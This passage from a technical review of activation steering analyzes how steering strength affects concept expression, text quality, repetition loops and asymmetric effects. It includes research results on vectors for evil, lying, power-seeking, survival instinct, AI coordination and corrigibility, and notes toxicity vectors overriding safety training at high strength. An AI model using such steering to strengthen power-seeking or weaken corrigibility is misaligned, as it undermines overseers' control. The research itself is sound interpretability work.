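Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller Qwen 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They steered toward twelve concepts, including character traits such as evil, joy, lying and sycophancy and topics such as math, coding and medicine. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts expressing it. In the main experiments, the steering vector was the model's average activation over these texts minus its average over 500 texts it had generated from an empty prompt. They added the vector at every position of the input prompt, usually at a middle layer.

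Of the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200, most rose in probability to a peak and then fell as steering strength increased, while a few kept rising, as Theorem 3.3 predicts. Steering toward joy favored words like "happiness" and "laughter", and steering toward evil favored "murderous" and "terror". The peaks still appeared in tests that used only 10 texts on each side, steered only the last token, or subtracted texts about the opposite concept.

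This is good evidence for the shape of the curves and weaker evidence for the rest of the theorem. Tokens chosen because they are likely at α = 200 are nearly all target tokens, so the plots can't show whether off-target tokens peak earlier. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest M will dominate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this when they steered the last layer, but generally not at intermediate layers, where later layers change which tokens become more likely. When they steered early layers, the dominant tokens were often unrelated to the concept.

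The S-curve predicted for whole concepts appeared less consistently. In the additional experiments, Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the prediction as partially verified, "more often true than false". Concepts that are harder to recognize, such as lying, gave messier curves than joy. Results were less consistent for Llama 2 than for the other models, and they were erratic in early layers.

Where punctuation took over, the model produced degenerate text and the share of texts with the concept dropped. This drop cannot happen in the simplified model, because the target concept gains probability at every α. The most likely source of the discrepancy is the later layers, which the theory omits, though the experiments did not isolate it.

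Other departures came from errors by the judge model. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from texts with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly labeled as evil. Most of this early spike disappeared when the researchers added examples of sad or dark text that should not count as evil to the judge's instructions. They also compared four judge models, and the three trained to follow instructions gave similar S-curves, while a small base model gave unreliable ones.

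### Normalization and the angle

Because normalization discards the length of the steered activation and keeps its direction, the effect of adding αv in a real model depends mainly on the angle between the steered activation and v. If h and v start out perpendicular and the added vector is k times as long as h, the cosine of that angle is:

cosine = k / √(1 + k²)

The cosine is 0 when the activation has no component along v and 1 when it points along v. The table shows how the cosine changes as the added length grows, and what fraction of h's original size remains after normalization, which is 1/√(1 + k²). The last two columns assume, for illustration, that the behavior has log-odds of −3 without steering and that full alignment with v would add 8.

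| Added length relative to h | Cosine | What remains of h | Log-odds with normalization | Log-odds on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −3.0 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 4.2 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 4.8 | 29 |

Adding a vector half as long as the activation h has almost half the effect of infinite steering. Doubling the added length from 2 to 4 times that of h raises the cosine with the steering direction by only 0.08, but cuts what remains of h nearly in half. Past this point, more steering barely strengthens the concept but keeps removing the content that the model computed from the prompt. At extreme α, the output no longer depends on the prompt.

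The log-odds in the table can never exceed 5, or a probability of 99.3%. If full alignment added only 4 instead of 8, the log-odds would level off at 1 and the probability at 73%. The limit on the angle can therefore produce a plateau well below 100%, which the ceiling on probability cannot. A behavior that levels off at 73% may have a steering vector that the later layers respond to weakly.

*Angular Steering* (2025) makes the same argument geometrically. Adding αv to an activation h rotates it within the plane containing h and v, always by less than 180 degrees. As α grows, the activation's direction approaches that of v but never passes it.

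The calculation can also run backward, from a desired angle to the coefficient it requires. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, derived the general formula for a steering vector of length 1. Write s for the cosine before steering and t for the target cosine:

α = ‖h‖·( t√(1 − s²)/√(1 − t²) − s )

If the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation h, it must be 0.58 times as long as h for the steered activation to have a cosine of 0.5 with the steering vector. A cosine of 0.9 requires 2.1 times the length of h, and 0.99 requires 7.0 times. The required length grows without limit as the cosine approaches 1.

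This account assumes that an activation's direction matters and its length does not. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this assumption on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to recognize truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment from activations. On one sentiment dataset with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe given the full activations was 92.5% accurate. Accuracy was 92.4% after they rescaled every activation to length 1. A probe given only the length was 53.4% accurate, which is close to guessing. The pattern was the same for the other models and datasets.

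Probes show where the information is, but not whether the model uses it. A second experiment, by Aparin and Gaintseva, addresses that gap by comparing ordinary steering with a version that shrinks the steered activation back to its original length without changing its direction. The two versions had similar effects on behavior and perplexity at every strength tested. But when they set the angle separately for each token, letting the activation grow longer preserved fluency much better at high strength than keeping its length fixed. The angle therefore explains the plateau in the concept's expression better than it explains the quality of the text.

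Normalization is not the only proposed reason why log-odds flatten. Xu and colleagues attribute it to their decay factor D from the previous section, on the theory that later layers can't reliably interpret activations far from the normal ones. It has this form:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−r)

Here α₀ is the coefficient at which the steered activation comes closest to the normal region, L sets how quickly the decay begins, and r sets how steep it becomes. With α₀ = 0, r = ½ and L equal to the squared ratio of the lengths of h and v, the product α·D(α) is proportional to the cosine formula above. Normalization alone would therefore produce a curve that their formula fits perfectly, so the close fits they report can't distinguish the two explanations. The explanations differ when r is above ½. The steering term then peaks and shrinks back toward zero, which weakens the model's preference for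 the concept, whereas the cosine rises at every α.

### Why judged trait scores form an inverted U

Judged trait scores often rise to a peak and then fall. Bas and Novak (2025) measured this inverted U across 50 behaviors in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. The scores can fall even when the probability of the concept's tokens does not. In the three-word example at α = 4, "ecstatic" has a probability of 96%, so a model that drew every word from that distribution would write "ecstatic" ten times in a row about 70% of the time. Real models update their predictions after each word, but the example shows how a text can consist almost entirely of joyful words and still not read as if a joyful writer wrote it.

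Xu and colleagues separate the two effects by treating the probability of an answer that shows the concept as the probability that the answer is usable (utility) times the probability that a usable answer leans toward the concept (preference). As α grew in their experiments, preference rose and flattened, while utility was highest near α = 0 and then declined. Because one factor rises while the other falls, their product can peak at an intermediate α.

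The following example takes the preference column from the 5% baseline and slope of 1.5 used above. The share of usable answers is invented.

| α | Leans toward the concept | Usable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 1 | 19% | 98% | 19% |
| 2 | 51% | 90% | 46% |
| 3 | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 96% | 20% | 19% |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 5% |

The last column peaks at α = 3, although the preference for the concept is still growing there. At that coefficient, 40% of the answers are unusable, so the highest trait score comes at a setting that is a poor choice for anyone who needs readable text. If the text stayed usable at larger coefficients, the peak would be higher and occur at a larger α.

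Xu and colleagues measured utility as the total probability of the two prepared answers for each prompt, so a good answer worded differently lowers it. Their method also assumes that preference and utility are independent. The measure shows that steering moves the model away from the prepared answers, but not how much of that shift reflects a loss of quality.

Whether a trait score falls at all depends on what the judge counts. The judge in the eleven-model tests accepted any text with a word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense, so the score could follow an S-curve with no decline. Bas and Novak used stricter criteria. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 separately for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question, with trait instructions specific to each behavior. The trait score still fell at high α, even though coherence was scored separately. This is probably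 because a broken sentence can't express deception or extraversion. However, Bas and Novak did not publish token probabilities, so a real weakening of the trait could also have contributed.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) provides the clearest evidence for the role of the judge, in an experiment with difference-of-means vectors on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Between steering factors of 0.2 and 0.4, the concept score rose from 0.50 to 0.82, while the combined score for fluency and following instructions fell from 1.01 to 0.25. At a factor of 4, the combined score was 0.04, but the concept score was still rising because the judge detected the concept in text that was no longer coherent. The concept score alone therefore shows no peak, and the combined score alone shows no benefit from strong steering.

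Many studies merge the ratings into one number, which builds the inverted U into the measurement. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), GPT-4o rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following instructions and for fluency, under the rules of a steering benchmark called AxBench. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, for concept, fluency and obedience. A text rated 2 on all three scores 2, and a text rated 2 for the concept and 1 for each of the others scores 1.2. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, however strongly the text shows the concept. The overall score must therefore fall to zero once the text stops being fluent. It peaks at the coefficient beyond which the losses in fluency and obedience outweigh the gain in the concept, and the concept rating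 can still be rising after that point.

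## How quality declines and why text collapses

At small steering coefficients, the damage to a model's predictions grows with the square of the coefficient α, so weak steering does little damage. At very large coefficients, the damage stops growing because the output no longer depends on the prompt. Text usually becomes unusable somewhere between these extremes, often with invented facts or clumsy wording at first and repetition later.

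### Why the first steps are cheap

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed the cost in their simplified model, using cross-entropy as the measure of quality. Their Theorem 3.8 gives the increase in cross-entropy near α = 0:

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½·V·α²

Here M(z) determines how strongly steering favors token z. V is the variance of M(z) across tokens, weighted by their probability after a given prompt, then averaged over prompts in proportion to how common they are.

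The formula has no term proportional to α, and the reason is visible in the exact expression for a single prompt. Steering multiplies each p(z) by exp(αM(z)) and rescales, which raises the cross-entropy by:

ΔCE(α) = log Σ p(z)·exp(αM(z)) − α·(average M without steering)

The slope of this expression is the average M at strength α minus the average M without steering. At α = 0 the two averages are equal, so the slope is zero. Intuitively, a perfectly trained model already assigns the best possible probabilities, so its loss is at a minimum, where a small step in any direction changes it very little. The slope grows at a rate equal to the variance of M, which is where V comes from.

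If M were the same for every token, softmax would cancel it and steering would have no effect. The more M differs between likely tokens, the more steering changes their probabilities. In the earlier three-word example, "ecstatic", "happy" and "tired" had probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and M values of 2, 1 and −1, which gives V = 1.21.

| α | Exact rise in cross-entropy | ½·V·α² | Probability of a joyful word |
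|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 2.42 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 4.69 | 5.45 | 0.999 |

Beyond α = 2 the exact curve is almost a straight line, so the quadratic law holds only near zero. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* had earlier reported an α² trend in measurements on real models, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that it was unclear whether that trend was meant to hold only near zero.

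They conclude that steering necessarily degrades global performance, which is true if performance means cross-entropy, because cross-entropy in this setup counts every departure from the unsteered model as damage, including the change the user wanted. Part of the variance comes from the gap in M between joyful words and other words, which is also the slope of the concept's log-odds, and the rest comes from differences within each group. In the example, the gap accounts for 1.14 of the 1.21, so almost all of the measured damage is the intended effect. A more joyful model predicts ordinary web text less well even if its own writing is as fluent as before.

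The zero slope also depends on testing the model on the same kind of text it learned from. On any other text, the slope at α = 0 is the average M the model expects minus the average M of the tokens that actually occur. If the text contains more of the concept than the model expects, the slope is negative and a little steering improves predictions. This would explain why Turner and colleagues' wedding vector lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings.

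Taimeskhanov and colleagues also measured cross-entropy in real models, on a million tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. In every model, the curve was U-shaped around α = 0 and flat at large α. The U-shape is weak support for the theorem, since almost any smooth curve with a minimum near zero looks quadratic close up. A stronger test would be whether V predicts how steep the U is for a particular vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues plot that comparison for the simplified model.

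### Linear gains against quadratic costs

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf and colleagues set the two sides against each other. At small coefficients, the desired behavior increases in proportion to α, while the model's general helpfulness falls with α². Write g for the gain per unit of α and c for the cost coefficient, both in the same units:

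net benefit = gα − cα²

The net benefit is largest at α = g/(2c), where it equals g²/(4c). Near zero, the gain rises with the coefficient while the cost stays almost flat, so a small enough positive coefficient always beats no steering, provided the vector works at all. A coefficient 50% above or below the best one loses a quarter of the maximum net benefit. At twice the best coefficient the net benefit is zero, and anything stronger is worse than not steering.

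A vector has no single optimal strength, because the optimum depends on how much quality a given change in behavior is worth to the user, a judgment hidden in the units. In the three-word example, if a user values one unit of cross-entropy as much as 100 percentage points of joyful words, the best coefficient is 0.40 under the parabola and 0.42 under the exact curves. For a user who cares twice as much about quality, the best coefficient under the parabola falls to 0.20.

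Both laws also hold only locally. If g is large compared with c, the formula can place the optimum at a strength where the behavior has already saturated or the text has broken down. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead suggest first finding the largest α before clear degeneration, such as a few tokens taking nearly all the probability, and then searching below it for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a fixed limit.

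### What steering costs in practice

According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Stickland and colleagues found in *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) that large coefficients could reduce performance by about as much as halving the computation used to pretrain the model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also tested models steered toward evil on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, using a version where guessing earns 25%. Scores fell as α increased.

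Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, measured how much steering reduced the quality of summaries. They steered thirteen Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarized chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Their difference-of-means vectors controlled topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. For the last three, they built each vector from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in the target property. They tried eleven coefficients from −5 to 5, usually on 250 documents per setting.

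GPT-5 mini rated a sample of 250 summaries from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the source, fluency and simplicity, as a check on the automatic metrics. The simplicity ratings follow α, so this test evidently used the readability vector. The table also gives the share of distinct word pairs, which falls when a text repeats itself.

| α | Faithfulness | Fluency | Distinct word pairs | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
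| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| −0.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

In the positive direction, all of the gain in simplicity occurs by α = 0.5, and the summaries only get worse after that. In the negative direction, most of the effect occurs by α = −1, where fluency has dropped by 0.04. At α = 2, the summaries lose more than half their fluency and gain almost nothing in simplicity.

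When Braun and colleagues read the outputs, they saw quality decline in two stages beyond about |α| = 2. First, the model invents facts that suit the steering direction. For example, one news article covered criticism of Finnair after it wrongly denied flying over Ukraine. With positive-sentiment steering at α = 1.5, Llama-3.2-1B wrote that people had praised the airline for reassuring its passengers. At higher strength, the model repeats words associated with the steering vector.

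They also counted contradictions of the source by hand, in 25 news summaries per setting at α = −1.5, 0 and 1.5. Llama-3.2-1B produced 10, 4 and 9 contradictions with sentiment steering, and 7, 4 and 5 with readability steering. The larger Llama-3.1-8B produced 3, 1 and 4 with sentiment steering. The samples are too small to settle any single comparison, but every steered count is above its baseline. Sentiment steering probably does more harm than readability steering because making a summary of bad news cheerful requires changing the content, while simplifying it only requires changing the wording. That could also explain why fluency falls faster than faithfulness in the table above, the reverse of the order they describe.

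Toxicity vectors reduced quality the most. For Llama 8B, quality fell substantially at coefficients above 1, while under sentiment steering, comparisons with human-written summaries stayed stable between −1.5 and 1.5. Toxic text appeared only from α = 2, when the summaries were already degrading. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the vector can apparently overcome only at strengths that also degrade the text. Quality declined less in larger models at the same strength. They suggest, without having tested it, that the extra layers can absorb the intervention.

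Prompting barely affected quality. On Llama-3.2-1B, asking for a positive summary raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1, while steering alone gave 0.20 at α = 1 and 0.79 at α = 2. On Gemma 12B, steering with a matching prompt reached a sentiment of about ±0.5 at α = ±0.5, whereas steering alone needed an α of about ±1.5. If quality loss grows with the square of α, a third of the dose causes a ninth of the loss. At the same α, however, the combination hurt quality more than steering alone, so the benefit comes from using a smaller α.

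In another test, they skipped the vector at any token where the activation already lay further along the steering direction than the average positive training example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the effect. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from steering activations that are already far enough along that direction, although steering those tokens also contributes to the intended effect.

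### Why extreme steering erases the prompt

At large α, normalization determines the outcome. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the logits of a steered transformer as:

logits = W·Norm(h + αv + R(α))

Here R(α) is the later layers' response to the steering, and W is the matrix that produces the token scores. R(α) stays bounded because every later layer reads a normalized copy of the stream, while the steering term αv grows without limit. Once αv is 20 times as long as everything else combined, the sum points within 3 degrees of v, whatever the prompt was. Proposition 4.1 gives the limit:

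logits → W·Norm(v)

At that point the model predicts the same next token for a question about tax law as for a poem, because the probabilities depend only on which tokens the steering vector promotes.

In real models, cross-entropy levels off at large α because the model ends up ignoring its input and giving the same token probabilities at every position. The best possible fixed probabilities are the overall frequencies of each token in the text, so the plateau can't be lower than the cross-entropy those frequencies would give. In the simplified model, which has no normalization, cross-entropy keeps rising with α.

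A few tokens then dominate. At α = 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean" for the math vector; "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for the medical vector; "superior", "brilliant" and "impeccable" for the sycophancy vector; and "okay", "yeah" and "whatnot" for the apathy vector. The tokens for the lying vector matched its concept less closely and included "absurd", "thieves" and "spiritual". Taimeskhanov and colleagues listed only some of the tokens, all of them whole words, so the published examples probably look tidier than the full output.

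The proposition applies when the researcher adds the vector at every position. If the researcher does not steer the last position, its activation keeps what the model computed there, and the steered positions can influence it only through attention, whose output is bounded. This may be why Turner and colleagues, who steered only the first few tokens, got readable text with a vector nearly ten times as long as the activations they added it to.

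Any nonzero vector has this limit, including a random one. A meaningful vector and a random vector should both eventually erase the prompt, but differ in the words that remain. The proposition does not give the coefficient at which this happens, and it need not be the same for both vectors. Turner and colleagues tested a random vector of the same length as their anger vector and the text stayed coherent, but this doesn't show whether both vectors would break the text at the same coefficient. Testing that would take a full sweep of coefficients using random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, with coherence scored at each step.

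### How favored words turn into loops

Proposition 4.1 describes one prediction at a time. Collapsed summaries often consist of one word repeated many times, whereas a model that drew every word independently from a fixed distribution would produce a jumble of favored words. When Braun and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-1B strongly toward toxicity, its summary of an article on household energy bills was one expletive repeated over and over. Strong steering in the opposite direction produced a long run of "and". With weaker steering toward toxicity, the summary still mentioned the article's subject, but insults and broken phrases interrupted it.

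A likely cause is feedback. Each word the model writes becomes part of the context for the next one, and language models tend to give a higher probability to words that have already appeared. To use an invented number, each repetition of a word might add 0.8 to the log-odds that it comes next. This feedback sometimes traps even unsteered models in loops, and steering makes a loop far more likely to start.

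| Repetitions so far | Chance of repeating, starting from 1% | Chance of repeating, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 2% | 36% |
| 2 | 5% | 55% |
| 3 | 10% | 73% |
| 4 | 20% | 86% |

The chance of five repetitions in a row is about 1 in 5 million in the first case and 1 in 40 in the second. Raising the initial probability 20-fold makes the run about 120,000 times more likely, and the run largely sustains itself once it starts.

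The loops of "and" fit this explanation, since a vector away from toxicity would not obviously favor "and", a common word that may have started a run by chance. The evidence is only suggestive, because Braun and colleagues show what the loops look like but did not test what sustains them. One direct test would be to remove the vector after a loop has begun. If the loop continued, the repeated words in the context would be sustaining it, and if it stopped, the vector would be.

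### The off-manifold account

Xu and colleagues explain the decline by assuming that training concentrates the activations for ordinary inputs in or near a small region of activation space, which they call the activation manifold. They also assume that later layers have learned to interpret activations from this region, and interpret an activation less reliably the farther it is from the manifold. Steering moves the activation along a straight line, which eventually leaves the region.

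They apply this account to both preference and utility, the two quantities behind the inverted U, and measure utility as the log-odds of P, the total probability of the two prepared answers for each prompt:

utility = log(P / (1 − P))

As α moves away from zero in either direction, utility falls gradually and then settles at a low level. Xu and colleagues model this with the same kind of decay factor D(α) that they use for preference:

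utility = β_u·D(α) + b_u

They fit the constants β_u and b_u to the data, and fit D separately for preference and utility. The utility formula, unlike the preference formula, has no term proportional to α, because they assume that the steering vector is roughly perpendicular to the direction that represents competence at the task. Under this assumption, steering harms utility only by making activations harder to read.

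For difference-of-means vectors, the utility formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the measured curves on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It fit the curves for scaled-up weight changes about as closely, so this kind of decline is not specific to adding vectors. As with preference, a close fit is weak evidence because the formula has eight adjustable numbers.

The fit also can't show that the manifold is the cause. A prepared answer of 30 tokens with an average probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of about one in a billion. For probabilities that small, the utility log-odds are almost identical to the log-probability of the answers, so utility is nearly cross-entropy with the sign reversed. Close to its peak at α₀, D(α) is approximately the parabola 1 − r(α − α₀)²/L, and far from the peak it goes to zero and leaves a plateau. The theorem and proposition of Taimeskhanov and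 colleagues give the same two shapes without any manifold. Because the fitted D comes from the same curves it is supposed to explain, deciding between the accounts would take a separate measurement of how far steered activations lie from normal ones.

The account also gives no way to calculate the width of the usable region before running the sweep, and it does not explain why unreliable reading should produce loops rather than some other kind of error. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions may be less accurate for very large or diverse models, which may not have such a well-structured manifold.

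### Training a vector to cost less

If part of the damage comes from the choice of vector, a better vector should allow more steering for the same loss of quality. Xu and colleagues tested this with a training method called SPLIT, which optimizes the vector directly. Write C₊ for the cross-entropy of the answer that shows the concept and C₋ for that of the opposite answer. Training minimizes:

loss = λ₊C₊ + λ₋C₋ + γ·max(0, θ − (C₋ − C₊))

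The difference C₋ − C₊ is the preference log-odds, so the last term raises preference only until it reaches the margin θ. The other two terms keep both answers likely. Without them, the vector could raise preference by making the opposite answer extremely improbable, which would ruin the text.

The table compares vectors made in three ways. RePS is an earlier method that also trains on preferences between answers. The AxBench column gives the harmonic-mean score described earlier.

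| Model | Vector | Psychopathy questions | Power-seeking (0–4) | AxBench (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 50% | 1.87 | 0.50 |
| | difference of means | 53% | 2.95 | 1.06 |
| | RePS | 98% | 3.61 | 1.56 |
| | SPLIT | 99% | 3.62 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | none | 50% | 2.24 | 0.47 |
| | difference of means | 55% | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| | RePS | 88% | 3.63 | 1.64 |
| | SPLIT | 98% | 3.65 | 1.65 |

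Both trained vectors perform much better than the difference-of-means vector, but SPLIT's lead over RePS is small. When Xu and colleagues changed Gemma's weights instead of adding a vector, RePS had slightly higher AxBench scores (1.64 against 1.62 for full weight updates, and 1.65 against 1.64 for a compact form). Showing that SPLIT delays the loss of utility would require full curves of utility against α for each method, not single scores. SPLIT's success does show that the difference of means is far from the best vector available, and that some of the loss of utility in studies that use it is avoidable. It does not show that the off-manifold account is correct, because the manifold is not part of SPLIT's objective.

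### Forced choices drift to chance

On questions with fixed answers, collapse shows up in the answer probabilities rather than as gibberish. When Bigelow and colleagues steered beyond the range where the S-curve holds, up to their maximum of ±10, the probability of the answer matching the persona moved back toward 50%. This happened even after long prompts with many examples of the persona, which normally bring the probability close to 100%.

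They interpret this as steering pushing the activations outside the region where the model represents its beliefs linearly. Because the questions are balanced between "Yes" and "No", a return to 50% does not show that the model has become undecided. A model that answers "Yes" every time also scores exactly 50%, as does one that always gives "Yes" a probability of 90%. Proposition 4.1 predicts a fixed answer, because at extreme strength the logits no longer depend on the question. The examples in the prompt also lose their influence, which fits this prediction. To tell a fixed answer from indecision, a researcher would have to plot the probability of "Yes" separately for the "Yes" questions and the "No" questions.

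Behavior broke down at different coefficients for different datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the threshold was higher for narcissism, the persona that also responded less to small coefficients and to examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model has a weaker signal for narcissism, so steering and examples both affect it less. A simpler possibility is that the narcissism vector was shorter than the others and so needed a larger α both to change behavior and to break it, though this would not explain why the persona responded less to examples.

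### Whether the break is sudden

Quality seems to fail more abruptly in some sources than in others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' cross-entropy curves bend upward near zero and later level off, and Xu and colleagues describe a gradual decline in utility. The GPT-5 mini ratings seem to drop more suddenly. Fluency fell by only 0.05 between α = 0 and α = 1, then by another 0.48 between 1 and 2.

Part of the difference comes from how quality is measured. The share of distinct word pairs in the same summaries fell by 0.09 at α = 1 and by 0.40 at α = 2, about four times as much, as expected if the decline is quadratic in α. The loss in fluency grew about elevenfold between the same two doses. A judge may overlook a few awkward repetitions but mark a text down heavily once there are many.

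Text length can also turn a gradual rise in errors per token into a steep drop in the share of texts that stay intact. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing the text at α = 1, and this chance grows in proportion to α². Among 150-token summaries, 86% would then stay intact at α = 1, 55% at α = 2 and 9% at α = 4. Half of the texts would derail at α ≈ 3.7 for 50 tokens, 2.1 for 150 tokens and 1.5 for 300 tokens. A coefficient that is safe for short answers could therefore ruin long ones, even if the model has no internal threshold.

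This kind of compounding probably explains only part of the decline. If fluency followed the same type of curve, the small loss at α = 1 would imply a rating of about 0.79 at α = 2, but the measured rating was 0.45. Feedback from repeated words could explain the rest of the drop, because it makes the frequency of long runs rise much faster than the probability of any single repetition.

Testing only widely spaced steering strengths makes it harder to locate the point where quality breaks down. Braun and colleagues tested no strengths between α = 2 and α = 5, and Bigelow and colleagues tested none between 3 and 5 or between 5 and 10. Smaller steps around the point where ratings begin to fall would show whether quality drops gradually or suddenly.

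Repetition may be the earliest sign of declining quality. Braun and colleagues found that the share of distinct word pairs was their most sensitive measure of text quality at moderate strengths. It had already fallen from 0.93 to 0.88 at α = 0.5, when the judge still rated fluency at 0.99. Some of that drop may be harmless. Simpler language repeats more word pairs because it uses a smaller vocabulary, so a steering vector for plain writing lowers this score even when the text is fine.

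## Why adding and subtracting a vector have unequal effects

Adding and subtracting a steering vector at the same strength rarely change a behavior by equal amounts. Part of the imbalance comes from measuring behavior in probabilities, and it disappears on the log-odds scale. The rest can remain because the behavior may already be near its ceiling, the reversed vector may not represent the opposite behavior, or the text may break down at a lower strength in one direction.

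The imbalance can be calculated from a score f at three coefficients:

asymmetry = f(α) + f(−α) − 2f(0)

The asymmetry at strength α is zero when the score rises as much at α as it falls at −α, and positive when the rise is larger. If the log-odds are linear in α, the asymmetry is zero at every strength. Steerability cannot detect a difference between the rise and the fall.

### Baselines far from 50%

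In the earlier example with a 5% baseline, α = 1 raises the probability to 19% and α = −1 lowers it to 1%. The gain is 14 percentage points and the loss is 4, although both steps change the log-odds by 1.5. If one unit of steering multiplies the odds by k, the ratio at a baseline p is:

gain / loss = (k(1 − p) + p) / (1 − p + kp)

The ratio is 1 at p = 0.5, approaches k for very rare behaviors, and approaches 1/k for nearly universal ones. With k = 4.5, the vector seems 3.7 times better at adding a behavior than removing it when the baseline is 5%, and the reverse when the baseline is 95%.

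*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) shows this effect in Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer model. Mráz and Shenk built a difference-of-means vector that points from short-term answers toward long-term ones, and scaled it to length 1 so that α is the length of the added vector. They tested strengths up to ±128, which is 36–63% of the length of the activations, depending on the layer. With steering at layer 44, the model chose the long-term option on 100 held-out questions 40.6% of the time at −128, 74.3% without steering and 91.4% at +128.

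Subtraction therefore moved the choice by 34 percentage points and addition by 17. In log-odds the shifts are 1.44 and 1.30, a difference well within the error bars. The percentages exclude answers that the researchers' parser could not classify, which made up 2% of answers at −128, 7% without steering and 12% at +128. If most of these answers leaned toward the short term, the effect of addition would be smaller than it appears.

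The same conversion works for the answer probabilities that Panickssery and colleagues published for Llama 2 7B at α = −1, 0 and 1. The table leaves out sycophancy and myopic reward, for which adding the vector lowered the probability.

| Behavior | Points at α = −1 | Points at α = +1 | Log-odds at α = −1 | Log-odds at α = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | −44 | +27 | −1.96 | +1.74 |
| Refusal | −32 | +15 | −1.37 | +1.04 |
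| Hallucination | −42 | +9 | −1.90 | +0.75 |
| Coordination with other AIs | −15 | +45 | −0.89 | +1.95 |
| Survival instinct | −7 | +28 | −0.33 | +1.15 |

After the conversion, most of the imbalance disappears for corrigibility and refusal, but for the other three behaviors one direction remains at least twice as strong as the other. The conversion is approximate because it starts from probabilities averaged over 50 questions.

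### Behaviors near their ceiling

A model that already shows a behavior strongly has little room to show more of it. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built vectors for ten personality traits and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the steered answers from 0 to 100. Five of the traits are shown below.

| Trait | α = −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
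| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Subtracting the "calm" vector lowers the rating by 41 points, while adding it raises the rating by only half a point. The large drop shows that the vector does affect the rating, so the small gain at positive α indicates a ceiling. A lack of room to rise does not explain every weak response. "Self-interested" starts near zero and gains only 13 points by α = 2, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training.

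Adding a vector without also subtracting it cannot show whether a flat curve means the trait is already near its maximum or the vector has no effect. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits on Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b at coefficients from 0 to 2.5. They labeled a trait "natural" if its unsteered rating was at least 70 and steering raised it by no more than 10 points. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models, with average gains of 3.8 and 2.4 points respectively. These traits were probably already near their maximum, but subtracting the vectors would show whether the vectors affect them at all.

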